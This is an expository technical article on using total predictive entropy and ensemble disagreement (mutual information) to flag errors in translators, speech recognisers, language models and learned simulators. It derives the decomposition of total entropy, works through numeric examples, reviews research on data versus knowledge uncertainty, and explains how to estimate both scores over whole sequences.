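# Total predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement as signals of error in neural sequence predictors

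## What a sequence predictor outputs and what counts as an error

A neural sequence predictor is a neural network that produces its output one step at a time, with each step depending on the steps before it. Examples include machine translators, speech recognisers, the language models behind chatbots, and the learned simulators that some robots use to predict how objects will move. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong output often looks as fluent as a right one. Engineers therefore want a number that they can compute without knowing the right answer and that is high when an output is probably wrong. One way is to run several networks, called an ensemble, on the same input and measure how uncertain their predictions are. Total predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement are two such measures.

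### Next-token prediction

Text predictors work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is often a whole word, but text in other languages is split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. At each step the network takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "all" is added, "the" gets 0.77. Each later prediction depends on the network's own earlier output, so a wrong token near the start can lead to more errors.

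A translator does the same thing with the source sentence as an extra input. Suppose the source is the French "Le chat dort". The network might give "The" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "cat" 0.8 after "The", and "sleeps" 0.5 after "The cat". The probability of the whole translation is the product, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. (Real systems also predict a marker for the end of the sentence, which the example leaves out.) In general, for an input x and an output y of L tokens,

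P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x).

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, build their treatment of translation and speech recognition on this factorisation.

A good translation can have a low product. "The cat is sleeping" is as good as "The cat sleeps", but if "is" has a probability of 0.4 after "The cat" and "sleeping" has 0.95 after that, the product for the whole sentence is 0.27. The network has split its probability between two correct translations, and neither reaches 40%. Length also lowers the product. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a product of 0.36.

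### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For K possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Each side of a fair coin contributes 0.5 × 0.693, so the coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one outcome has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the likely outcome contributes 0.010 and the unlikely one 0.046, for a total of 0.056 nats. Entropy is zero when a single outcome has all the probability. It is largest, at ln K, when all K outcomes are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means 10.8 nats. Real predictions usually sit far below that ceiling. The four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.21 nats, and the next step, where "the" dominates, has 0.71.

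Entropy depends only on the predicted distribution, not on the correct answer. A recogniser that puts 99% probability on the wrong word makes a confident error, and its entropy is 0.056 nats, the same as if the word were right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes an image classifier that wrongly labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%.

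### Ensembles and the mean prediction

An ensemble is a set of networks, called its members, that all perform the same task. Engineers often build one by training the same design several times from different random starting weights. Malinin and Gales trained ten translators for each of two language pairs in this way, and six speech recognisers. Given the same input and the same text so far, the members return somewhat different probabilities. The mean prediction is their average, taken token by token:

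p̄(y) = (p₁(y) + … + p_M(y)) / M,

where M is the number of members and p_m(y) is now the probability that member m gives to token y. If three members give "sleeps" 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean prediction gives it 0.5. The ensemble writes a sentence by choosing a token from the mean prediction and passing that same token to every member for the next step. There are other ways to pool. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result, but total entropy uses the plain average.

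One reason to use an ensemble is that it produces better output, with uncertainty scores as a by-product. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, the share of wrong words on clean audiobook recordings fell from 5.6% with a single recogniser to 4.2% with an ensemble of six, and on harder recordings from 14.7% to 11.3%.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members hides how much they disagree. Suppose there are two members and two possible tokens. If both members give 50% to each token, the mean prediction is 50/50, with 0.693 nats of entropy. The mean is the same if one member gives 99% to the first token and the other gives 99% to the second, even though the members are then confident in different tokens and each member's prediction has only 0.056 nats of entropy.

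### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may well give 50% to each answer in both cases. A dictionary settles the question about the word, but the coin stays unpredictable however much one learns about it. Uncertainty about the coin is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains because several outcomes really are possible. Uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove, such as not knowing what the word means, is called knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

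Language models face both data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies open-ended dialogue as a case of data uncertainty, since one prompt has many valid replies. It classifies questions about niche technical subjects or events after training as cases of knowledge uncertainty.

The boundary depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes of objects may overlap when a model receives one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it receives a second, so adding an input may remove uncertainty that looked permanent. Researchers also disagree about what knowledge uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one giving an event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Knowledge uncertainty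 is maximal here if it is defined as disagreement between the plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many plausible models remain.

Ensemble disagreement therefore estimates knowledge uncertainty in one sense of the phrase, and it can fall short even in that sense. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that if all the members fail to capture something, for instance because the networks are all too small, that failure causes no disagreement among them. So a score's name is a poor guide to whether the score identifies errors. Finding out requires comparing the score with errors, which requires a definition of an error.

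### What "wrong" means in different tasks

Errors are easiest to define in speech recognition, because a recording normally has one correct transcript. A program aligns the recogniser's output with a human transcript and counts the words that the recogniser substituted, inserted or dropped. The word error rate is this count divided by the number of words in the human transcript. The same alignment can be used to label individual tokens. Malinin and Gales marked each substituted or inserted token as an error, and found that 3.8% of tokens were wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 41.2% on recordings of meetings. Dropped words are harder to handle because they leave no token to score.

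Errors are harder to count in translation. A translator can reorder a sentence or choose a synonym and still be right, so token-by-token comparison with one human translation would mark good words as errors. Malinin and Gales call token labels ill-posed for translation for this reason, and instead score whole sentences with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. They note that high overlap indicates a good translation, but that a good translation can also have low overlap. Some apparent failures of an uncertainty score on translation may therefore be due to BLEU rather than the uncertainty score.

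Readers of translations care about meaning. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) studies English translations of Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. A fluent sentence in these translations may omit a doctrinally important phrase or reverse who did what to whom. It may also differ from the published translation only because "dukkha" has several defensible English renderings, which is not an error.

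When a question has a definite answer, a reply is correct if it gives that answer, however it is worded. "Charles Darwin" and "It was Darwin" both correctly answer the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, although a language model gives the two strings different probabilities. Wording doesn't affect correctness in arithmetic problems either. A program that a model writes counts as correct if it does what the task requires, however the code is arranged.

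Learned simulators need another definition of error, because their errors are distances. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, test a simulator on a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. They compare the block's predicted position with its true position, in pixels of a 512-pixel frame. The true scene is itself simulated by ordinary physics software, which also draws the images. The limbs of the T are 30 pixels thick, so an error of 10 pixels is a third of a limb's width. Whether that counts as wrong depends on what the robot is trying to do and how far ahead the prediction runs. Khan and Šiljak measure error one step ahead, from the last three images of the true scene, and over imagined runs of up to 50 steps. In the imagined runs, the learned simulator receives one starting image and after that only its own earlier predictions and the planned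 actions.

Their simulator also differs from a text predictor by returning a single predicted state at each step, with no probabilities attached, so there is no entropy to compute. The spread of predicted states across an ensemble of such simulators still measures disagreement, but it is not part of any total entropy.

### The review queue

An uncertainty score is useful when people cannot check every output. Metzger had three language models translate 15,493 Pali passages, far more than the few people competent in Pali could examine closely. Commercial translation has a milder shortage of reviewers, and *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes pipelines that mark high-scoring translations as needing very little human attention. A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the outputs, say, can use the score to choose which ones. Only the order of the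 scores matters for this purpose, so doubling every score would not change the selection. A system with no reviewer can use the same ordering to withhold its most uncertain answers, and a robot can stop and replan.

In Metzger's tests, the best score for ordering translations by risk came from a panel of stronger language models that read each source passage and its translation and rated the quality. Reviewing the riskiest 10% by this score caught 81.6% of the major errors in a sample of 3,000 items, compared with about 10% expected from a random selection of the same size. Other language models labeled the errors in that sample, using a human translation as a reference. The score also ranked best among those tested against 500 items that Metzger judged by hand. Metzger also tested a form of disagreement, the distance between one model's translation and other models' translations of the same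 passage, but it added only a secondary signal. However, this measure compares finished texts from different systems, not the probabilities inside an ensemble.

An ensemble provides two scores that could be used to order the queue. Total entropy is the entropy of the members' mean prediction, and it is high whenever the averaged probabilities are spread out, whatever the reason. Disagreement is how much the members' predictions differ from one another, and it is one part of total entropy.

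Disagreement is only one part of total entropy, but it can be more useful than the total. Suppose every member of an ensemble translating "Le chat dort" splits its probability evenly between "sleeps" and "is". Total entropy is high, although either word leads to a correct sentence. Disagreement is zero, so a reviewer using it wouldn't spend time on this sentence. But if a recording is noisy and every member of a speech recogniser gives 50% to "fifteen" and 50% to "fifty", disagreement is again zero even though only one word is right and the ensemble will be wrong about half the time. Ranking by total entropy puts that transcript near the front of the review queue, where it belongs. If every member gives 99% to the same wrong word, both scores are low and neither flags the error.

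*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes that a single model's entropy and the disagreement between models capture complementary failures, and combines the two. A reviewer who must pick one ordering needs to know for which tasks, inputs and ensembles disagreement is a better signal of error than total entropy, which includes disagreement.

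## How total entropy contains disagreement

For any ensemble, input and preceding text, total entropy exactly equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus their disagreement. Ranking outputs by disagreement therefore means ranking them by total entropy minus that average. Whether the subtraction helps a reviewer depends on whether the average is related to errors.

### Deriving the identity

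Take a single step of a sequence. Member m gives token y the probability p_m(y), and the mean prediction p̄(y) is the average over the M members. Total entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y),

where Σ_y is a sum over the vocabulary. Now write out the first p̄(y) as the average that it is, and leave the one inside the logarithm alone:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m [ −Σ_y p_m(y) ln p̄(y) ].

The quantity in brackets is a cross-entropy. It is the average value of −ln p̄(y) when the tokens come from member m. Since −ln p̄(y) is the same as −ln p_m(y) + ln(p_m(y)/p̄(y)), the bracket splits in two, and

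H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The first term is average member entropy and the second is disagreement. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value usually changes if p and q swap places. Disagreement is the average divergence of the members from their mean, also known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a token from its prediction. Disagreement is also called "mutual information" because it is how much someone who sees only the token learns, on average, about which member it came from.

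Disagreement is never negative. For any positive t, ln t is at most t − 1, so −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. It equals zero only when p and q are identical, so disagreement is zero only when all members make exactly the same prediction. Disagreement also never exceeds total entropy, because the other term, average member entropy, cannot be negative. (This upper bound is for discrete outcomes such as tokens. The entropy of a continuous quantity, such as a position, can be negative.)

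The number of members sets a tighter limit. Each of the M members has weight 1/M in the mean, so p_m(y) is at most M times p̄(y), and no member's divergence from the mean can exceed ln M. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) state the bound in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* as the logarithm of the number of members or classes, whichever is smaller. For ten translators the bound is 2.30 nats, while total entropy over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can reach 10.8 nats. If the mean prediction has an entropy of 5 nats, more than half of it must be average member entropy, however much the ten translators differ.

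### Examples with two members

The table gives the probability that each of two members assigns to the first of two possible tokens, and the resulting scores in nats.

| First member | Second member | Mean | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
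| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.431 | 0.333 | 0.098 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |

The first two rows show the earlier pair of ensembles, which have the same 50/50 mean. In the second row, nearly all of the total entropy is disagreement. The divergence formula also gives 0.637, because each member's divergence from the mean is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.50) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637.

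Sorting the last two rows by total entropy puts the pair at 0.60 first in the review queue, with 0.673 against 0.431 for the pair at 0.99 and 0.70. Sorting by disagreement reverses the order, because the pair at 0.60 has zero disagreement and the other pair has 0.098.

If the mean prediction is calibrated and there are only two possible tokens, no score can rank predictions by their chance of error better than total entropy, which always rises with the chance that the likelier token is wrong. For example, a calibrated ensemble that gives its chosen token a probability of 0.845 is wrong 15.5% of the time, and one that gives it 0.60 is wrong 40% of the time. Disagreement can do better when the mean prediction is overconfident and the differences between members reveal this. It can also do better when both tokens lead to a correct output, as "sleeps" and "is" did.

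A large vocabulary also weakens the case for total entropy. Suppose the mean prediction gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining half, total entropy is 0.693 nats. If a thousand other tokens share it equally, total entropy is 4.15 nats. If these probabilities are taken at face value, the chance of error is 50% in both cases.

### Origins in active learning

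The decomposition is a standard result of information theory. Its use in machine learning owes much to active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Calculating this reduction directly is hard because there may be very many parameters, or infinitely many, and the program would have to update the model for every possible label of every candidate. But mutual information is symmetric, so the information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label. They could instead compute the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of predictions under individual parameter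 settings. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It selects examples for which the averaged prediction has high entropy but the predictions under individual settings have low entropy.

The same term appeared earlier in a method called query by committee. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), McCallum and Nigam computed it as a KL divergence in 1998.

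Houlsby and colleagues also tested selection by total entropy alone. It did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, because it doesn't account for label noise. On many of their real datasets it did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the total entropy, so the two scores are nearly equal when those predictions are almost certain.

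*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) treats average member entropy as data uncertainty and disagreement as knowledge uncertainty, as did *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* earlier that year. One of its tests used 750 points from a curve with more noise in some places than others. Disagreement was high where the points were sparse, but total entropy did not reliably identify those places. After 150 rounds of choosing new data by disagreement, the model's average log-likelihood on test data was −1.79, compared with −1.92 when total entropy was used (higher is better). The gap was wider on a simulated control problem, with 1.18 for disagreement and 0.57 for total entropy, and negligible on a third problem where the two scores behaved alike.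 Malinin and Gales later applied the decomposition to translation and speech recognition, using it on each token given the text so far and extending it to whole sequences.

These successes are weak evidence about finding errors, because choosing training data and reviewing outputs call for different examples. Labeling a hopelessly noisy recording does little to improve a model, so active learning should avoid it, but reviewers should check the model's transcript of that recording early.

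### Other measures of spread

Researchers have measured the spread of an ensemble in several other ways, and some papers use the word "disagreement" for these too.

Expected pairwise KL divergence compares the members with one another rather than with their mean, by averaging KL(p_m ‖ p_n) over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. It is never smaller than disagreement and has no upper limit. For two members at 0.99 and 0.01, it is 2.25 nats. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, it rises to 4.60, while disagreement only rises from 0.637 to 0.692. Pairwise divergence is therefore very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and it is infinite if one member gives zero probability to a token that another gives a nonzero probability.

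Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the formula for disagreement. It is the average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_m), and it equals expected pairwise KL minus disagreement. For the members at 0.99 and 0.01, this is 2.25 − 0.64 = 1.61 nats. Its main attraction is that, for whole sequences, it can be estimated from outputs the ensemble has already produced, without a separate run of each member.

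Variance is a simpler measure of disagreement, and it also works for models that output no probabilities, such as Khan and Šiljak's learned simulator. For a given token, it is the average squared distance between each member's probability, p_m, and the mean, p̄. If two members assign the token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70, each is 0.145 from the mean, so the variance is 0.021. Depeweg and colleagues give a decomposition for variance that parallels the one for entropy. For whether a particular token comes next, p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p_m(1 − p_m) plus the variance between members. In this example, 0.131 = 0.110 + 0.021.

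When members differ only slightly, disagreement is approximately half the sum, over all tokens, of each token's variance divided by its mean probability. Dividing by the mean probability gives extra weight to differences over unlikely tokens. For members at 0.99 and 0.70, the approximation gives 0.080, while the exact value is 0.098. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses this kind of expansion to explain why variance-based scores track mutual information, and to divide disagreement among the classes that contribute to it.

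Vote counts need the least information. Each member votes for the token it considers most likely, and the score is either the entropy of the votes or the share of members outside the majority, called the variation ratio. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists both alongside KL divergence as ways to measure disagreement in a committee of models. Votes ignore how confident each member is. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two members, which give the first token probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. They vote for different tokens, so vote entropy is at its two-member maximum of 0.693 nats, although their predictions are almost the same and their disagreement is only 0.0002 nats. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.70, both members vote for the first token and the score is zero. Houlsby and colleagues found that selection by votes, like selection by total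 entropy, did poorly on their noisy artificial dataset.

| Measure | What it needs from each member | Add this | To get this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Full distribution | Average member entropy | Total entropy |
| Expected pairwise KL | Full distribution | Average member entropy | Average pairwise cross-entropy |
| Reverse mutual information | Full distribution | Total entropy | Average pairwise cross-entropy |
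| Variance of a token's probability | Probability of that token | Average member variance | Total variance |
| Vote entropy | Favourite token | No second term | – |

Of these measures, only disagreement and average member entropy sum to total entropy. Malinin and Gales concluded that mutual information alone decomposes "cleanly". Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, call this conclusion erroneous, because expected pairwise KL and average member entropy also sum to the average pairwise cross-entropy. They would use that sum as the total. They argue that any member might be the true model, while the mean prediction may match no plausible model, so the members should be compared with one another.

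### Do the parts measure data and knowledge uncertainty?

Many papers treat average member entropy as a measure of data uncertainty and disagreement as a measure of knowledge uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept that the two quantities add up to total entropy but reject this interpretation of them. Their experiments, and most of those that followed, are on image classification, where a model makes one prediction per image, unaffected by earlier outputs.

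One of their objections is that disagreement measures conflict rather than ignorance. A learner who knows nothing about a biased coin considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. One would expect this learner's knowledge uncertainty to be at its maximum, but only 0.19 of the 0.693 nats of total entropy is disagreement, and the other 0.50 is average member entropy. A learner who has narrowed the options to 0 and 1, as in Kirchhof and colleagues' example, knows more, yet all 0.693 nats are disagreement.

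Disagreement also changes when the members' predictions all shift by the same amount. Two members that give the first of two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 have a disagreement of 0.020 nats, while two at 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.062, although both gaps are 0.20. Wimmer and colleagues regard this as a defect, since the learner seems equally well informed in both cases. It is less clearly a defect for finding errors, because the members at 0.79 and 0.99 give the second token probabilities that differ by a factor of 21.

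Average member entropy is computed from the members' own predictions, so it can be a poor estimate of how noisy the data are when the members have learned little. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. More training data does not make a photograph less ambiguous, so an estimate of data uncertainty should settle at a constant. Their supplement reports that average member entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 with 1% of the data and 0.05 with all of it. Much of the apparent data uncertainty in the small sample was therefore due to how little the networks had learned.

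In another experiment, they reduced the resolution of the photographs until accuracy collapsed. As resolution fell from 100% to 5%, total entropy rose from 0.12 to 0.74, but disagreement fell from 0.07 to 0.04 because the ensemble members made similarly uncertain predictions. The fall in disagreement may be reasonable for a measure of knowledge uncertainty, since more training would not restore the lost detail. But it means that only total entropy worked as a warning of errors.

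Disagreement also depends on the number of members. In the same supplement, going from five members to ten raised disagreement from 0.059 to 0.071 for the ensemble trained on all of CIFAR-10, while average member entropy stayed at 0.048. Small ensembles miss part of the spread that a larger one would capture. One can still rank outputs from a single ensemble, but a threshold set with five members should not be reused with ten.

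Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two estimates differ in practice. They applied the decomposition to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For every method, the rank correlation between average member entropy and disagreement was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that the two scores put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

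Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a model knows less about them. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and attributed the rest to the formulas. They also found that an ordinary network's uncertainty and the score from a separate detector of unfamiliar images had a correlation of only 0.15.

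Total entropy is the sum of average member entropy and disagreement. If these two parts rank every output in the same order, total entropy ranks them in that order too. When the parts are highly correlated, total entropy and disagreement therefore select much the same outputs for review, and any advantage of one over the other comes from the minority of outputs that the parts rank differently.

Later work disputes how much the correlation proves. *Not Just How Much, But Where* points out, about Mucsányi and colleagues' result, that even two perfect estimates would be correlated on a dataset where ambiguous images are also unfamiliar. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that the right test is whether each estimate stays unaffected by the other kind of uncertainty. By this test, they found that an ensemble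 trained from scratch on ImageNet gives sound estimates of knowledge uncertainty, but its estimates of data uncertainty still fail.

Training from scratch may matter here. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, and de Jong and colleagues report that fine-tuned models behave differently from models trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation between estimated knowledge uncertainty and data uncertainty of 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. The kind of input also matters. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, found strong correlations among many uncertainty scores on familiar images and much weaker ones on unfamiliar images.

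Part of the correlation is arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues show that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of average member entropy and disagreement, and that the restriction is severe when the members are confident. Suppose nine of ten members give a token 100%, and the tenth gives it 95% and a second token 5%. Total entropy is 0.031 nats, of which 0.020 is average member entropy and 0.012 is disagreement (the parts are rounded). With two possible tokens, no other arrangement of ten members with the same total entropy has more disagreement. They proved the two-class case, and for more classes they have a conjecture that fits their simulations.

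The restriction applies when average member entropy is below ln 2 divided by the number of members, which is 0.069 nats for ten members. A sequence predictor that is nearly certain of its next token often falls in this range. Disagreement can then be large only if at least one member assigns most of its probability to tokens other than the favoured one. In Christensen and colleagues' image experiments, larger networks were more confident, and disagreement shrank to about 20% of total entropy for the largest network. Adding members raised that share.

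Several researchers have proposed new measures to address the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), for example, responds to Wimmer and colleagues' objections by measuring uncertainty separately for each class.

### What papers call "total uncertainty"

"Total uncertainty" means different things in different papers, so comparing it with "knowledge uncertainty" does not always mean comparing total entropy with disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues use the phrase for total entropy. Depeweg and colleagues use it for both total entropy and total variance. In their 2023 proposal, Schweighofer and colleagues use it for the average pairwise cross-entropy, which for members at 0.99 and 0.01 is 2.31 nats, more than three times the total entropy of 0.693.

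Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) define total uncertainty as a cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and an approximation of the true model. They consider three choices for each, which gives nine versions of the measure. When the mean prediction is used for both, total uncertainty is the total entropy, but they count all of it as data uncertainty and none as knowledge uncertainty, so the same number appears in their results as both total and data uncertainty.

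Malinin and Gales use "total uncertainty" for both total entropy and the negative log-probability of the token the ensemble produced. These can be very different. If the mean prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 0.845 and 0.155, total entropy is 0.431 nats whichever token the ensemble produces. The log-probability score is 0.168 if it produces the likelier token and 1.864 if it produces the other. So when "total uncertainty" beats disagreement, the result may apply only to the log-probability score, and total entropy may do no better than disagreement.

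## From single tokens to whole sequences

Reviewers check whole translations or transcripts, so an uncertainty score must cover a complete output. The definitions carry over if each possible output y counts as one outcome. Total entropy is then

H = −Σ_y P(y | x) ln P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the ensemble's probability for the whole output. Disagreement is still total entropy minus the average entropy of the members' own distributions.

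The sum over outputs has too many terms to compute exactly, because a vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L different outputs of L tokens. Malinin and Gales gave their translation models a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows 1.6 billion outputs of two tokens and about 10^129 outputs of 28 tokens. Each output needs its own run of the model, so every sequence-level score is an estimate from a handful of outputs.

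### Estimating total entropy

Entropy is the average of −ln P(y | x) over outputs drawn from the ensemble, so it can be estimated by sampling S outputs, drawing each token at random from the mean prediction, and averaging their values of −ln P. For example, a draw of "The cat sleeps", with a probability of 0.36, contributes 1.02 nats, and a draw of "The cat is sleeping", at 0.27, contributes 1.31. Malinin and Gales call this a joint-sequence estimate. It can be noisy because unlikely sentences have very large values of −ln P. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that such sentences dominate the average.

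A second procedure uses the chain rule of entropy, by which the entropy of a sequence is the sum, over positions, of the average entropy of the next token given the text so far. The program draws outputs as before, but at each step it records the entropy of the entire next-token distribution rather than the log-probability of the chosen token. It adds these entropies along each output and averages the totals over outputs.

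Both procedures converge to the exact total entropy as the number of samples grows, but the chain-rule estimate usually needs fewer samples for the same accuracy. If the output is a single token with two options, whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the chain rule gives the exact entropy, 0.325 nats, from any one sample. The joint-sequence estimate from one sample is 0.105 nats nine times out of ten and 2.303 nats otherwise.

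Real translators and recognisers rarely sample at random, since random sampling often produces poor text. They use beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Malinin and Gales kept 5 for translation and 20 for speech. They reuse the finished outputs for the entropy estimate, so it costs nothing extra. Beam search returns each output only once, however probable it is, so they weight output b by

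π_b = P(y_b | x)^(1/T) / Σ_k P(y_k | x)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over the outputs in the beam. The temperature T controls how much the less probable outputs count. For three outputs with probabilities of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.09, the weights are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.13 at T = 1, and 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31 at T = 10. In this example the weights ignore the 28% of probability that lies outside the beam, so the result is only an approximation to total entropy.

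The best settings depend on the purpose. A high temperature helped Malinin and Gales detect unfamiliar inputs to a translator but not to a speech recogniser. For finding errors, they used only the top output, because including alternatives makes the score less specific to the output being checked.

### Averaging members per token or per sequence

So far P(y | x) has meant the product of the mean predictions at each step, which Malinin and Gales call a product of expectations. The alternative is to compute each ensemble member's probability for the whole output and average these probabilities, which they call an expectation of products.

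Suppose a speaker reads out two numbers, and the recording leaves it unclear whether they end in "-teen" or "-ty". One recogniser gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.9 and "fifty" 0.1, then "sixteen" 0.9 and "sixty" 0.1. Another swaps the probabilities at both steps. In both recognisers, the second prediction doesn't depend on the first word.

| Output | First member | Second member | Average per token | Average per sequence |
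|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen sixteen | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| fifty sixty | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| fifteen sixty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| fifty sixteen | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Averaging per token gives each word a probability of 0.5 at each step, so all four outputs are equally likely and total entropy is 1.39 nats. Averaging per sequence preserves each member's consistency across steps, and total entropy falls to 1.16 nats.

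Averaging the members' probabilities for a whole sequence is equivalent to reweighting the members after each token. After "fifteen", the first member has a weight of 0.9 because it gave that word nine times the probability the second member did. The ensemble's probability for "sixteen" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Only the per-sequence average fits the decomposition for whole outputs, which assumes that every token of an output comes from the same member. However, the per-token average produces slightly better outputs. Malinin and Gales measured a word error rate of 11.3% with it on the harder audiobook recordings, compared with 12.6% for the per-sequence average, and its translations of news text scored 0.2 BLEU points higher in both language pairs. They suggest that beam search, which makes its decisions token by token, benefits more from per-token averaging, but they say the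 reason remains unclear. A system can decode with one average and compute its uncertainty scores with the other.

### Estimating disagreement

For whole sequences, disagreement is how much one can learn from a complete output about which member produced it. One can estimate it exactly by picking a member at random, drawing a complete output from that member alone, computing ln(P_m(y | x) / P(y | x)), and averaging over many repetitions. This requires separate runs for each member, because in ordinary ensemble decoding all members receive the same tokens and none generates its own output.

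Summing the disagreement at each token of the ensemble's output takes less computation, but unlike the corresponding estimate of total entropy, this estimate does not converge to the exact value. The exact chain rule evaluates each member only on text that member would produce. This estimate instead evaluates every member on the ensemble's text, including openings to which that member gave almost no probability.

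In the recogniser example, adding up the disagreement at each word also overstates the disagreement over the whole sequence. Each member has an entropy of 0.325 nats per word, or 0.650 for both words, so exact disagreement under the per-sequence average is 1.164 − 0.650 = 0.514 nats. Calculated separately, the disagreement at each word is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, which adds up to 0.736 for the two words. That is more than ln 2, or 0.693, the most information any output can give about which of two members produced it. The sum is too high because "fifteen" already gives a good deal of information about which member produced the output, so "sixteen" adds less than it would on its own.

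The exact disagreement among ten translators is at most 2.30 nats for a sentence of any length, but the per-token sum can grow with every token. The two quantities may therefore rank long and short sentences differently, even with unlimited samples.

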